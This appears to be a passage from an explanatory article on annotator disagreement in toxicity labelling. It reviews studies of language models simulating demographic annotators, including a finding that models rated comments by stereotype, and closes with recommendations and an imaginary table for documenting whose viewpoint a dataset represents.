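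Predictions were worse for annotators who often disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error was 0.025 higher, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. If every rating and prediction were yes or no, that would mean 2.5 more wrong predictions per 100. The effect is modest, but it affects the people whose views a majority vote would already discard.

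The number of ratings an annotator had supplied made no significant difference to how predictable they were, although other researchers have warned that models are unreliable for people who supply few. So a dataset maker can't assume that collecting more labels from an unusual annotator will make that person as predictable as everyone else. But the study found only a correlation and didn't test what happens when the same person supplies more ratings.

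The algorithms may predict unusual annotators badly because they rely partly on what other people said. But some annotators may look unusual because they clicked carelessly, and random clicks can't be predicted. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Every annotator had at least one rating in the training data, so the results don't show that the algorithms could predict a viewpoint missing from that data.

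Another option is to have a language model stand in for the missing annotators. Sarumi and colleagues tried this with the Brexit tweets, where the simulated annotators agreed with one another much more than the real ones did. They also tried it with conversations in which people sometimes abused a chatbot. Eight people had labelled the original dataset, so the researchers gave Llama 2 eight personas based on them. Seven of the eight people most resembled the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia, and six of the personas were nobody's closest match.

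The researchers also trained classifiers on the labels for the Brexit tweets. With the human labels, a classifier given each annotator's identity along with the text had an F1 score of 77.6%, compared with 68.6% for one given only the text, so the annotators evidently differed in consistent ways. With the personas' labels, adding the persona's identity slightly lowered the score, from 72.2% to 69.4%, which suggests that the personas hardly had viewpoints of their own. The test has a serious weakness, though, because the prompt was about whether the tweets expressed hate towards Brexit, not towards immigrants.

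### Newer models and group opinions

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, ran a more thorough test with 23 newer models. The models rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale, and the politeness and intimacy of other texts. The researchers compared the probability a model gave to each rating with the ratings that members of a group chose. When given no description of an annotator, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators.

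Describing the annotator to the models often made their ratings match the annotators' ratings less closely. When the researchers told models to rate comments as a Black person would, the ratings from models trained to follow instructions moved further from those of Black annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators had rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the description raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet describing the annotator as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have followed a stereotype that these groups are easily offended.

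Versions of the models without instruction training generally moved closer to the groups, but they had matched people's ratings less well to begin with. Each Reddit comment had only about eight human ratings, so the figures for particular groups are rough.

A short demographic description of annotators leaves out most of the reasons their labels differ. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, demographic factors accounted for only 8% of the variation in people's labels for sexism.

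Amin and colleagues had better results when they asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic. They compared the answers with the opinions of real members of each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women.

That is an easy standard to meet. If 60% of women object to a comment, the average of four women's yes-or-no answers will typically be off by about 24 percentage points. But many datasets use panels this small, so a model's estimate could still be a useful addition.

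The models did worse with smaller and more specific groups. In a second dataset, about the safety of conversations with chatbots, their errors grew as the researchers combined more traits, such as race and education, to define a group. People were better than most of the models at estimating how men's and non-binary people's opinions of a particular comment would differ. Letting a model reason before it answered sometimes made its estimates worse, because it began to apply a general standard of toxicity instead of estimating what the group thought.

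The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Estimating a group's average opinion is easier than reproducing the range of opinions within it, and both studies found the models less reliable for some minority groups, whose viewpoints are often the ones a dataset lacks. A dataset maker would have to collect some labels from a group's members to check whether a model's estimates were accurate.

### What the documentation has to state

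The labels don't reveal v, so the dataset's documentation has to describe it. *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* (Cambo and Gergle, 2022) uses the term "model positionality" for a model's social and cultural position relative to the people who build it, label its data and use it. Cambo and Gergle support publishing lists of the choices behind a dataset, but doubt that readers can easily infer a social position from such a list. They therefore suggest that developers label some of the comments themselves and compare their labels with the annotators' and the model's.

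Dataset documentation often leaves out the most useful information. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 33 reported annotators' ages and 33 their genders, but only three reported their politics and seven their experience with the subject, social media or online abuse. Yet Sap and colleagues found that people's beliefs explained their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race did. Wang and colleagues could find no clear account of how the makers of 69 of the datasets had checked label quality. They recommend that dataset makers also document their own value judgements, since these shape the definitions and instructions.

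*HatePRISM* (2025) has a checklist for examining such datasets. Its questions include whether the annotators were representative of the groups that the comments target, and whether the dataset's makers recommend how to use the labels. Hartmann and colleagues add that documentation should identify the version of a tool and state where the tool's definition stops applying.

For a dataset that represents women who use a particular forum, the essential entries might look like this:

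| What to state | Imaginary example |
|---|---|
| Whose viewpoint it is, and why | 60 women who use the forum, because its owners want women to take part |
| Who is missing | Women who had already left; 20 volunteers who dropped out |
| The exact question | "Would this comment make you less likely to post here?" |
| What annotators saw | The comment and the five before it |
| How answers became labels | "Toxic" if at least three of five women said yes; the separate answers are also available |
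| Consistency | Women gave the same answer again for 85% of repeated comments |
| Comparison with another viewpoint | Men on the forum labelled 400 random comments and agreed with 70% of the labels |
| Date and version | March 2026, version 1 |
| Suitable uses | Predicting which comments discourage women from posting on this forum |
| Unsuitable uses | Measuring hate speech, or moderating other forums without further tests |

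The women's labels cannot provide the comparison with men. If the forum's owners also publish a language model's estimates of what men would say, they should keep those in a separate column and mark them as estimates.

Publishing more about annotators can put them at risk, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the danger is greatest for people who are already vulnerable. A rare combination of age, race and education may identify somebody. The forum's owners could publish totals for each trait without linking them to individual annotators. This would protect the women better, but other researchers could not check whether women of different ages had labelled the comments differently.

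Many people who use a classifier will never read the documentation for its training data, so the name of the label matters too. Someone who sees a score called "toxicity" may assume it applies to every reader. A name like "likely to discourage women from posting on this forum" is clumsy, but few people would make that mistake with it.
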